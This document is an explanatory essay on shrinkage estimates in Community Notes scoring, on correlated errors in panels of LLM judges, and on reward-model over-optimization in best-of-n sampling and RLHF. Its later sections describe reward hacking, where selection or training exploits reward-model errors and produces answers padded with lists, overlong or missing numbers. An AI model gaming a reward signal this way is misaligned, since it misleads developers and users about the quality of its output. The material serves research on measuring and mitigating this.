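Ratings run from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful). μ is the overall mean, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and i_n is the note effect, which determines whether the note appears. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, and is positive when the two lie on the same side of an axis. The algorithm infers this axis from the ratings alone, without labels for which raters are conservative or progressive.

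#### The penalty as a prior

The algorithm chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors plus a penalty of 0.15 times the square of each effect and 0.03 times the square of each viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, point out that each penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, like the penalty in the Epoch Capabilities Index. Hold everything except the note effect fixed, and let d be a rating minus the other three terms. With a penalty of λ, the best-fitting effect for a note with m ratings is

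i_n = Σd/(m + λ)

This is the average of d multiplied by m/(m + λ), so the estimate for a note with few ratings stays closer to zero. The factor m/(m + λ) is the usual weight on the data if λ = σ²/τ², where σ is the standard error of a single rating and τ is the true spread of note effects.

How much closer depends on a detail that the published formula leaves unclear. Wojcik and colleagues print the penalty after a sum over ratings, without brackets to show whether it counts once per note or once for every rating. Goyal and colleagues count it once per note. A program could also average the errors over ratings and the penalties over notes, which would in effect multiply 0.15 by the average number of ratings per note, about 17.5 in the 2022 data. The data weights would then be:

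| How the penalty counts | 5 ratings | 20 ratings | 100 ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once per note | 0.97 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Once per rating | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Averaged over notes | 0.66 | 0.88 | 0.97 |

A penalty counted once per note hardly shrinks even a note with five ratings, and one counted once per rating shrinks all notes equally. Only the averaged version gives much protection against lucky notes, and it is also the closest to what empirical Bayes might choose. If single ratings differ from their predictions by 0.3 and the true note effects have a spread of 0.2, λ should be 0.09/0.04, or about 2.3, compared with 2.6 for the averaged penalty.

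#### Why one side's approval is not enough

The ratio between the two penalties matters more than their size. Suppose every rater of a note has the same viewpoint f. Their shared approval could come from the note effect i_n or from the viewpoint product f · f_n, and the ratings can't distinguish the two. The algorithm therefore divides the approval in whatever way costs least, which leaves the note effect with a share of

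1/(1 + f² × 0.15/0.03) = 1/(1 + 5f²)

With f = 1, that is one sixth. The model's prior is that viewpoints explain more of the variation than quality does.

The next table shows the note effect for 20 ratings, with the penalty counted once per note. It assumes that the raters' viewpoints are known to be +1 or −1 and that each rater's expected rating of a typical note is 0.45, so a helpful rating is 0.55 above that.

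| Viewpoint +1 | Viewpoint −1 | Helpful ratings | Note effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 helpful | none | 100% | 0.09 |
| 18 helpful | 2 not helpful | 90% | 0.05 |
| 10 helpful | 10 not helpful | 50% | 0.05 |
| 18 helpful | 2 helpful | 100% | 0.54 |
| 10 helpful | 10 helpful | 100% | 0.55 |

With a display threshold of 0.40, only the last two notes appear. Birdwatch's earlier rule, which required 84% helpful ratings, would also have shown the first two. If the raters are evenly split between the two sides and both sides rate a note alike, it needs about 85% helpful ratings to reach 0.40, so the new threshold is about as strict as the old one.

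The table also shows that very few people can decide the outcome, which is a weakness. Two ratings from the other side raise the note effect from 0.09 to 0.54. With the averaged penalty, the note effect after those two ratings would be 0.41, barely above the threshold.

New raters are also a difficulty because the prior keeps their viewpoints near zero until they have rated enough notes. The model therefore treats them as neutral and attributes almost all of their approval to the note effect. Goyal and colleagues call this both a strength and a vulnerability, because it keeps the estimates stable but could let a group of new accounts from one side pass for impartial judges.

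#### Which raters count

The 2022 version also filtered raters. It dropped raters with fewer than 10 ratings and notes with fewer than 5, fitted the model, and gave each note a provisional label. It then kept only raters whose early ratings matched these labels at least 66% of the time, and fitted the model again. These filters, together with a check on the notes raters had written, removed about half of the raters.

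This filter doesn't shrink raters' scores to account for small samples. A rater needed only one early rating that counted, so someone who matched the labels half the time had a 50% chance of passing with a single rating, but a rater who matched 65 of 100 labels would be excluded.

Goyal and colleagues replace the cutoff with a sensitivity ρ_u for each rater, which multiplies the note effect in the prediction. The estimated note effect becomes Σρ_u d/(Σρ_u² + λ), so a rater whose ratings hardly follow note quality has little influence. On 45 million ratings from the six months before the 2024 US election, their method needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than the standard model to reach the same accuracy on notes with many ratings. Nobody knows the true quality of these notes, so accuracy here means how quickly an estimate approaches the value it reaches with many ratings. A bias that most raters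 share would remain, and raters who share it could gain influence. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) proposes weighting raters by how stable their past deviations are instead of by agreement with the majority.

#### The current version

Recent research still uses the original numbers. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026), which reproduces the algorithm from X's source code, gives the penalty on effects as 0.15, five times the penalty on viewpoints. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) also gives thresholds of 0.40 for showing a note and −0.08 for rating it unhelpful.

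Those settings describe the core model, which is only part of X's scoring system. X also announced a pilot of a new scoring method in November 2025, according to a public comment published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's moderation decisions. A core note effect above 0.40 therefore doesn't guarantee that a note appears today.

One viewpoint axis may also be too few. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fits the model with two axes to data from June 2026. Goyal and colleagues warn that extra axes may absorb noise, because a typical rater has rated fewer than 1% of all notes.

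### Do the displayed notes help, and what stays hidden

Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, tested the notes in survey experiments where some respondents saw a misleading post alone and others saw it with a note. In December 2021, respondents who saw notes chosen by the new type of algorithm were 41% less likely to agree with the post's claim, compared with 22% for notes chosen by the old 84% rule. In April 2022, with new notes and new respondents, the reduction was 26%.

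The team had used the first survey to help choose among several algorithms, so a winner's curse probably inflated the 41%. The second survey tested the chosen algorithm on fresh data, which makes 26% the better estimate. Selection may not explain the whole drop, because notes could enter the second survey with scores below the threshold for display.

Democrats and Republicans responded about equally, and 64% of all respondents found the notes helpful. But the researchers found no significant effect on whether respondents thought the post was accurate. They suspect that some people accept a factual correction and still feel that the post expresses a larger truth. None of these results measures how often the notes are right. The evidence on that is more indirect. For example, Goyal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which politically balanced groups of ordinary people judged news about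 as accurately as professional fact-checkers.

The main criticism of Community Notes is that most notes never appear. Fortune (2025) reported that the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas examined 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 and found that X had published fewer than 10%. Many unpublished notes may deserve to stay hidden, so this figure doesn't measure how many useful ones readers missed. But *Get Noted* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2025) describes how notes remain at "needs more ratings" when raters who usually disagree reach no consensus.

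*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) examined 1.9 million notes with 135 million ratings, using data on political divisions in 13 countries. As the title indicates, it attributes the problem to the design itself. The example with 20 raters shows the mechanism, since a correct note and a false note both get a note effect of 0.05 when one side rejects them. More ratings of the same kind would not raise the estimate, because they would only strengthen the evidence that the note divides people.

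Wojcik and colleagues chose this trade-off because they considered publishing a bad note worse than hiding a good one. It does the most harm during elections, when disputes over posts are most partisan and a late note helps little.

### Panels of AI judges

Since late 2025, AI accounts have also written Community Notes, but people still rate the notes, according to R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*. In evaluations of language models, AI often does the rating as well. A developer asks several models to judge an answer and takes a vote, hoping the models' mistakes will cancel out.

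Weighting the judges works well when their mistakes are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) simulated six judges of unequal accuracy and learned their weights with a Dawid-Skene-type algorithm, using beta priors on the error rates. The weighted vote beat the unweighted vote whenever the judges differed in quality.

Real judges gave a much less favourable result. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on four tests of 1,000 items each. Three tests involved reasoning about short texts, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Each item in these tests had labels from 100 people, and Kohli took the majority label as the truth. In the fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two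 answers, and each item had a fixed correct choice.

| Accuracy | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Vote weighted by known accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Predicted vote if errors were independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

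Weighting the judges' votes gained at most 0.8 percentage points, and Dawid–Skene lost 1.3 on MNLI. One reason is that the judges were about equally good, with error rates on MNLI ranging from 28% to 36%. The best judge should therefore get only about 1.3 times the weight of the worst, and weights this similar rarely change the outcome of a vote among nine.

Kohli identified the best single judge on the same 1,000 items used to measure its accuracy, which can make it look better than it is. If all nine judges were equally good, the best of them would look about 1 to 2 points too accurate. Its 6.5-point lead over the vote on SNLI is much too large to be explained by selection alone. Still, a developer without correct labels could not have picked it, and the best judge was Qwen3-32B on MNLI but Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI.

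### The limit set by shared errors

The larger reason is that the judges make the same mistakes. If k errors each have variance σ² and any two of them have correlation ρ, their average has variance

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

An average of independent errors would have the same variance with only

k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

judges, which is the effective number of votes. Ten judges whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent judges. As k grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than two.

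An error shared by raters of the same item carries over in full to the verdict, whereas luck shared by systems on a leaderboard cancels when one compares them.

The average correlation among Kohli's judges on MNLI was 0.39, which makes the nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. The first five were already worth 2.0. Choosing models from different developers hardly helped, because pairs from the same developer had a correlation only 0.05 higher than other pairs. The most correlated pair was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

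Ambiguous items, on which the majority of 100 people is not clearly right, might explain part of the correlation, but the effective number was still only 2.7 on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on RewardBench. Panels of ten people had an effective number of 4.0 to 5.8, though this comparison favours people because other people's labels defined the truth. The nine models date from 2024 and 2025, so the correlation among newer ones may differ.

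Shared errors also distort the weights that the algorithm sets. Suppose two judges are copies of each other with 60% accuracy, and a third, independent judge has 90% accuracy. The copies always agree with each other, and each agrees with the third judge 58% of the time. The agreement formula gives (2a − 1)² = 1 × 0.16/0.16 = 1 for each copy and 0.16 × 0.16/1 = 0.026 for the third judge. The estimated accuracy is therefore 100% for each copy and only 58% for the third judge.

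Some methods model the dependence directly. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation* uses Ising models, which include terms for pairs of judges that tend to vote together. Kohli cites but did not test another method, CARE, whose developers report up to 25% less error. Kohli did test weights based on the correlations between judges. These closed a fifth of the gap to the independent prediction on RewardBench but did worse than a simple vote on AlphaNLI.

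### What a few trusted labels add

No method that uses only the votes can detect a bias that all judges share. If every judge prefers longer answers, for example, the votes look the same as they would if longer answers really were better. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) similarly notes that the entropy of the votes, a common measure of disagreement, is zero for a unanimous panel whether the panel is right or wrong.

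On MNLI, Kohli's nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of those, or 9.1%. If the judges' errors had been independent, that rate would have been about 0.02%. The panel's vote was wrong on 37% of the disputed items, so a developer who sent only those items to human experts would find most of the panel's mistakes but miss the 29 unanimous ones.

Expert labels for a random sample of items, including those on which the panel is unanimous, can be used to estimate the panel's shared bias. A developer can then subtract that bias, as in prediction-powered inference. If an expert checks 100 random answers and disagrees with the panel on 20, the estimate of the bias has a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The labels also show whether the judges are 90% or 10% accurate, which can't be determined from their agreement alone.

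A hundred labels are much less useful for ranking the judges. Kohli's error rates on MNLI suggest a true spread in accuracy of about 2 percentage points. With 100 labels, the part of the noise that differs between judges has a standard deviation of about 3.7 points, so each judge's measured accuracy should get a data weight of about 0.25. Most of the measured difference between two judges would then be luck. A developer would do better to keep the weights nearly equal and use the labels to measure the panel's common bias.

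Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when the models under test are as capable as the automatic judges, no correction method can cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

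## Reward models: choosing the answer that scores highest

The panels in the previous case judge finished answers, but developers also use automatic judges to choose which answer a user sees. The judge is often a reward model, a language model that outputs a single number for the quality of an answer. Developers train it on pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. Training adjusts the scores until the difference between two answers' scores predicts which answer people prefer, using the same formula that Arena applies to votes.

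In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This requires no further training of the language model, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, warns that a larger n makes it easier to find answers that score highly because of the reward model's errors.

We can write an answer's score as x = θ + e, where θ is its quality as people would judge it on average and e is the reward model's error. Unlike the noise in most of the earlier cases, this error doesn't shrink when we repeat the measurement, because the model gives the same answer the same score every time.

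### The 2022 experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as n grows. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs. They then used one of the smaller models to pick the best of n answers and scored that answer with the gold model.

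They measured the strength of the selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which describes how far the distribution of selected answers has moved from the language model's ordinary answers. Let u be an answer's percentile by score, from 0 to 1. Ordinary answers have density 1 at every u, and the best of n has density nuⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) over selected answers. Since log u averages −1/n for these answers, the result is

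log n − (n − 1)/n

Gao and colleagues define d as the square root of this divergence. With gold scores shifted so that an ordinary answer averages zero, the winner's average gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where its height is α²/(4β). Past that point, true quality falls while the small model's scores keep rising, which Gao and colleagues call over-optimization. They chose the formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

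The paper shows α and β only in plots, so we use α = 1 and β = 0.2 as an illustration. With these values, the gain is 0.90 for 10 answers and 1.18 for 100. It peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, then declines slowly, to 1.16 with 60,000 and zero with about 200 billion.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their curves bent less. More training data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance.

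The gold model's scores can differ from a person's judgment, as one of the paper's examples shows. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers was a sponge. The best of 1,000 was a tornado, which the gold model scored much lower, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, which it scored slightly above the sponge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the gold model and what people want.

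### What the winner's curse predicts

Suppose quality and error are independent and normal, with standard deviations τ and σ. The expected quality of an answer with score x is then wx, where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²) is the usual data weight and the average answer has quality zero. If m_n is the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, the winner has

expected score = m_n√(τ² + σ²)

expected quality = m_n τ²/√(τ² + σ²)

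Both increase without limit as n grows. The table gives them for τ = σ = 1, alongside a case with heavy-tailed error, which the next section explains.

| Answers n | d | Normal error: score | Normal error: quality | Heavy-tailed error: score | Heavy-tailed error: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 2.2 | 1.09 | 2.1 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 3.5 | 1.77 | 4.2 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 4.6 | 2.29 | 8.3 | 0.65 |
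| 10,000 | 2.87 | 5.4 | 2.72 | 17.5 | 0.28 |

With normal error, half of the winner's score is error at every n, so the score overstates the answer's quality by a larger amount as n grows. The best of 10,000 answers is still better than the best of 1,000.

This case also explains part of the 2022 curve. m_n/d stays between 1.28 and 1.34 from n = 2 to n = 10,000, so under normal error both score and quality rise almost linearly with d, quality more slowly. The winner's curse therefore accounts for a low α but not for the βd² term, which bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues reach the same conclusion. They derive the data weight and note that quality would then have to keep rising.

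### Heavy-tailed error

Heavy-tailed error is one possible cause of a decline. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies answers whose score exceeds a threshold t. If error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average quality of these answers returns to that of an ordinary answer as t grows. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, their average quality grows without limit.

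The right-hand columns of the table show the same effect for best-of-n. Quality is normally distributed as before, and the error follows a t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. With up to 10 answers, the results hardly differ from the normal case. The winner's average quality peaks at about 1.33 with around 40 answers, then falls towards zero. With 10,000 answers, the winner scores 17.5 on average, and only 0.28 of that is quality.

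Tweedie's formula, from the case on online experiments, explains the fall. It requires one of the two parts of the score to be normal, and here that part is quality instead of noise. Exchanging their roles gives

E[θ | x] = −τ² · d/dx log m(x)

where m is the density of all scores. In this example m falls roughly as 1/x⁴ for large x, so the expected quality is about 4/x. A score of 20 indicates a quality of only 0.2, because a score that high almost always comes from one huge error.

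Developers often fine-tune a language model on reward-model scores by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for diverging from the original model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can also fail when the scores have heavy tails. The language model could give an answer with a very high score t in a fraction c/t of cases, which adds about c to its average score. As t grows, the divergence shrinks to zero.

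Reward models probably don't have such heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts with extreme scores but found no score high enough to cause the problem. However, the scores combine quality and error, so this is only indirect evidence about the error. A sample of 16,000 is also weak evidence about the best answer out of 60,000.

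### Error that depends on quality

Kwa and colleagues think the decline in the 2022 experiment came from error that depends on quality. In their example, quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly. For middling answers, with quality between −1 and 1, it adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of quality, so the reward model is unbiased in the usual sense.

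Very high scores nevertheless come almost entirely from middling answers, because only those can get a large positive error. The highest-scoring of 5 answers has an average quality of 0.60, but the highest-scoring of 100 has only 0.34. Average quality then rises to 0.40 for 1,000 answers and 0.46 for 10,000, and it approaches 1 in the limit, because the middling answers near the upper end of their range have the best chance of a very high score. Kwa and colleagues incorrectly state that the limit is zero, but their main point still holds, since quality stays bounded even though the error has light tails.

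Gao and colleagues suggest a similar mechanism for real reward models. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model learns to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting hard for the score then produces answers longer than any in the training data, at lengths where adding more no longer helps. At those lengths, error and quality are no longer independent, because the answers with the largest positive errors are too long.

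*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes best-of-n as subject to the winner's curse. It also states a theorem that, as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction or changes direction exactly once, which would make the best n easy to find. But the theorem needs a further condition, such as that average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. The example with noisy middling answers breaks this condition, and its true quality rises, falls and rises again as n grows.

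### Later tests of the curve

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the win rates of models trained this way, as judged by GPT-4, rise and then fall. They follow the curve that Gao and colleagues fitted for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d). Correcting for answer length didn't remove the decline.

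The main revision is a proposed formula for the effect of M, the number of comparisons in the training data. Gao and colleagues could not find a clean one. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose theirs in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the n, up to 8,192, that gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts.

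This peak gain grew with √(log M). For the smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The data for that model therefore don't distinguish √(log M) from log M, but the larger reward models gave somewhat clearer support for √(log M). Aouad and colleagues chose the best n on the same prompts they used to report its gain, so the reported gain is slightly inflated by a winner's curse.

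Their theory explains why more data has such a weak effect. If the qualities of possible answers are independent and normal with standard deviation τ, no way of using the comparisons can gain more than

τ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed divergence and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If p is 1%, having 10,000 comparisons limits the gain to 3.3τ from about n = 545, and having 100,000 limits it to 3.9τ from about n = 5,400. A developer with ten times as many comparisons can therefore usefully draw about ten times as many answers, but the limit on the gain rises by only 20%. Nobody can observe p directly, so a developer can use the formula to decide how to increase n as the data grow, but not to choose the starting n.

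### Equal and unequal shrinkage

Shrinking every score by the same data weight gives a better estimate of the winner's quality. In the normal example, it turns a score of 3.5 for the best of 100 into the correct average quality of about 1.8. But it leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't stop over-optimization by best-of-n.

Only a correction that differs between answers can change the choice. In theory, the right correction is to replace each score with the posterior mean of the answer's quality given the comparisons, as in the proof by Aouad and colleagues. The winner's expected quality then equals its expected score, as in the argument on selection after shrinkage, so a larger n never lowers the expected quality. A real reward model would need to shrink its less reliable scores more, which requires an estimate of how reliable each score is. Most remedies for over-optimization are attempts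 to do something like this without estimating a prior.

### Combining several reward models

A developer can train several reward models and treat their disagreement about an answer as a sign of uncertainty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine k scores:

- the average of the scores
- the lowest score
- the average minus λ times the variance of the scores

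Suppose five reward models give one answer scores of 5, 2, 2, 1 and 1, and another answer 2, 2, 1.8, 1.7 and 1.5. Averaging picks the first answer, 2.2 to 1.8, because of the single score of 5. Comparing the lowest scores picks the second answer, 1.5 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from each average (λ = 0.5) also picks the second, 1.8 to 1.1.

The penalty resembles unequal shrinkage but has no prior mean to pull towards, so an uncertain answer can lose any number of points. Taking the lowest score across reward models can be meaningless, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores for one prompt, and each model can add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) therefore adds a training term that keeps scores near zero.

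The two studies differ in design:

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the training comparisons | 7-billion-parameter gold model | people |
| Judge of the winning answers | the same gold model | larger reward model, and PaLM 2 |
| Differences between the five members | random seed in the final training | random seed in the final training or in pretraining |
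| Largest n | 12,500 | 64 |

Coste and colleagues ran their experiment once with correct labels and once with 25% of the labels reversed, to imitate disagreement between people. With correct labels, all three rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a single reward model, and none showed over-optimization. With reversed labels, the improvement reached about 75%, but the gold score declined at large n under averaging, though not under the other two rules. All five reward models were trained on the same reversed labels, so averaging could not remove the errors those labels caused.

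Eisenstein and colleagues found little difference between the rules. The average was usually at or near the top, and the lowest score did worse overall. The range of n may explain the disagreement with Coste and colleagues, because an average is most vulnerable to one member's extreme error when there are thousands of answers to choose from. With 64 answers, such errors are rarer, and a cautious rule also rejects some good answers.

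How the members came to differ mattered more. Before a language model is turned into a reward model, it is pretrained on a large body of general text. On the task of summarizing Reddit posts, the answers chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's answers in 85.3% of cases. Five members that shared a pretraining run raised this to 87.3%, and five with separate runs raised it to 90%. The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the members, so it may share some of their errors. The separately pretrained ensemble also did better on this task when the judge was PaLM 2, which was not trained on those comparisons.

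Training and running five reward models takes a lot of compute. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate the uncertainty from one trained reward model instead. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also uses one unmodified reward model, and applies the same kind of pessimism to best-of-n.

### Errors that all members share

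Errors that all members share limit what an ensemble can gain, as in a panel of AI judges. In the normal example with τ = σ = 1 and n = 100, if any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the winner's expected quality is 1.77 with one reward model, 1.98 with five and 2.05 with infinitely many. Five members thus provide three quarters of the possible gain. This fits Coste and colleagues' finding that a fourth member helped noticeably but a fifth added little. With independent errors, five members would reach 2.29.

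Penalizing disagreement doesn't help with the shared error either. The variance between members estimates only (1 − ρ)σ², so if they all overrate an answer equally, the penalty is zero.

Eisenstein and colleagues found several shared errors of this kind when they used ensembles for reinforcement learning. In the human comparisons for a chat assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the assistant's answers did. Summaries became twice as long when the reward was for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. In each case, the individual reward models led to much the same behaviour as the ensemble, even though the models came from separate pretraining runs.

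Best-of-n is less exposed to such errors at moderate n because it can only choose among answers the original language model already writes. In the same study, the larger reward model's scores started to fall only under reinforcement learning, which moved the language model much further from its original answers than best-of-n did with at most 64 answers.

### Limiting the selection

The other approach is to select less strongly. Khalaf and colleagues discuss soft best-of-n, which picks answer i with probability proportional to exp(λxᵢ), where xᵢ is its score, instead of always taking the top answer. Uniform shrinkage does affect this method. If two answers score 3 and 2 and λ is 2, it picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time. Halving both scores reduces this to 73%, exactly as halving λ would.

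Weaker selection helps only if true quality falls as scores approach the top of their range. With independent normal errors, it would just lower the expected quality of the chosen answer. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose HedgeTune, which finds the best n or λ from a set of answers that have both reward-model scores and true scores.

The true scores are the expensive part, but one set can serve for every n. Gao and colleagues used an estimator that sorts N scored answers from lowest to highest by reward model. Answer i wins in a share

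C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

of all possible groups of n, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With four answers and n = 2, the shares are 0, 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Weighting the true scores by these shares gives the expected quality of the best of n without drawing any new answers. As n approaches N, almost all the weight falls on a few top answers, so the estimate is least reliable for the largest n.

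In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge answers by win rate, the chance that people prefer the selected answer to another one. They argue that win rate is closer than average true quality to how developers train and test reward models. Best-of-n is still vulnerable to reward-model errors under this measure, but they propose a variant that provably avoids the problem without losing statistical efficiency. They also prove that earlier corrections, designed for average quality, are not the best choice for win rate.
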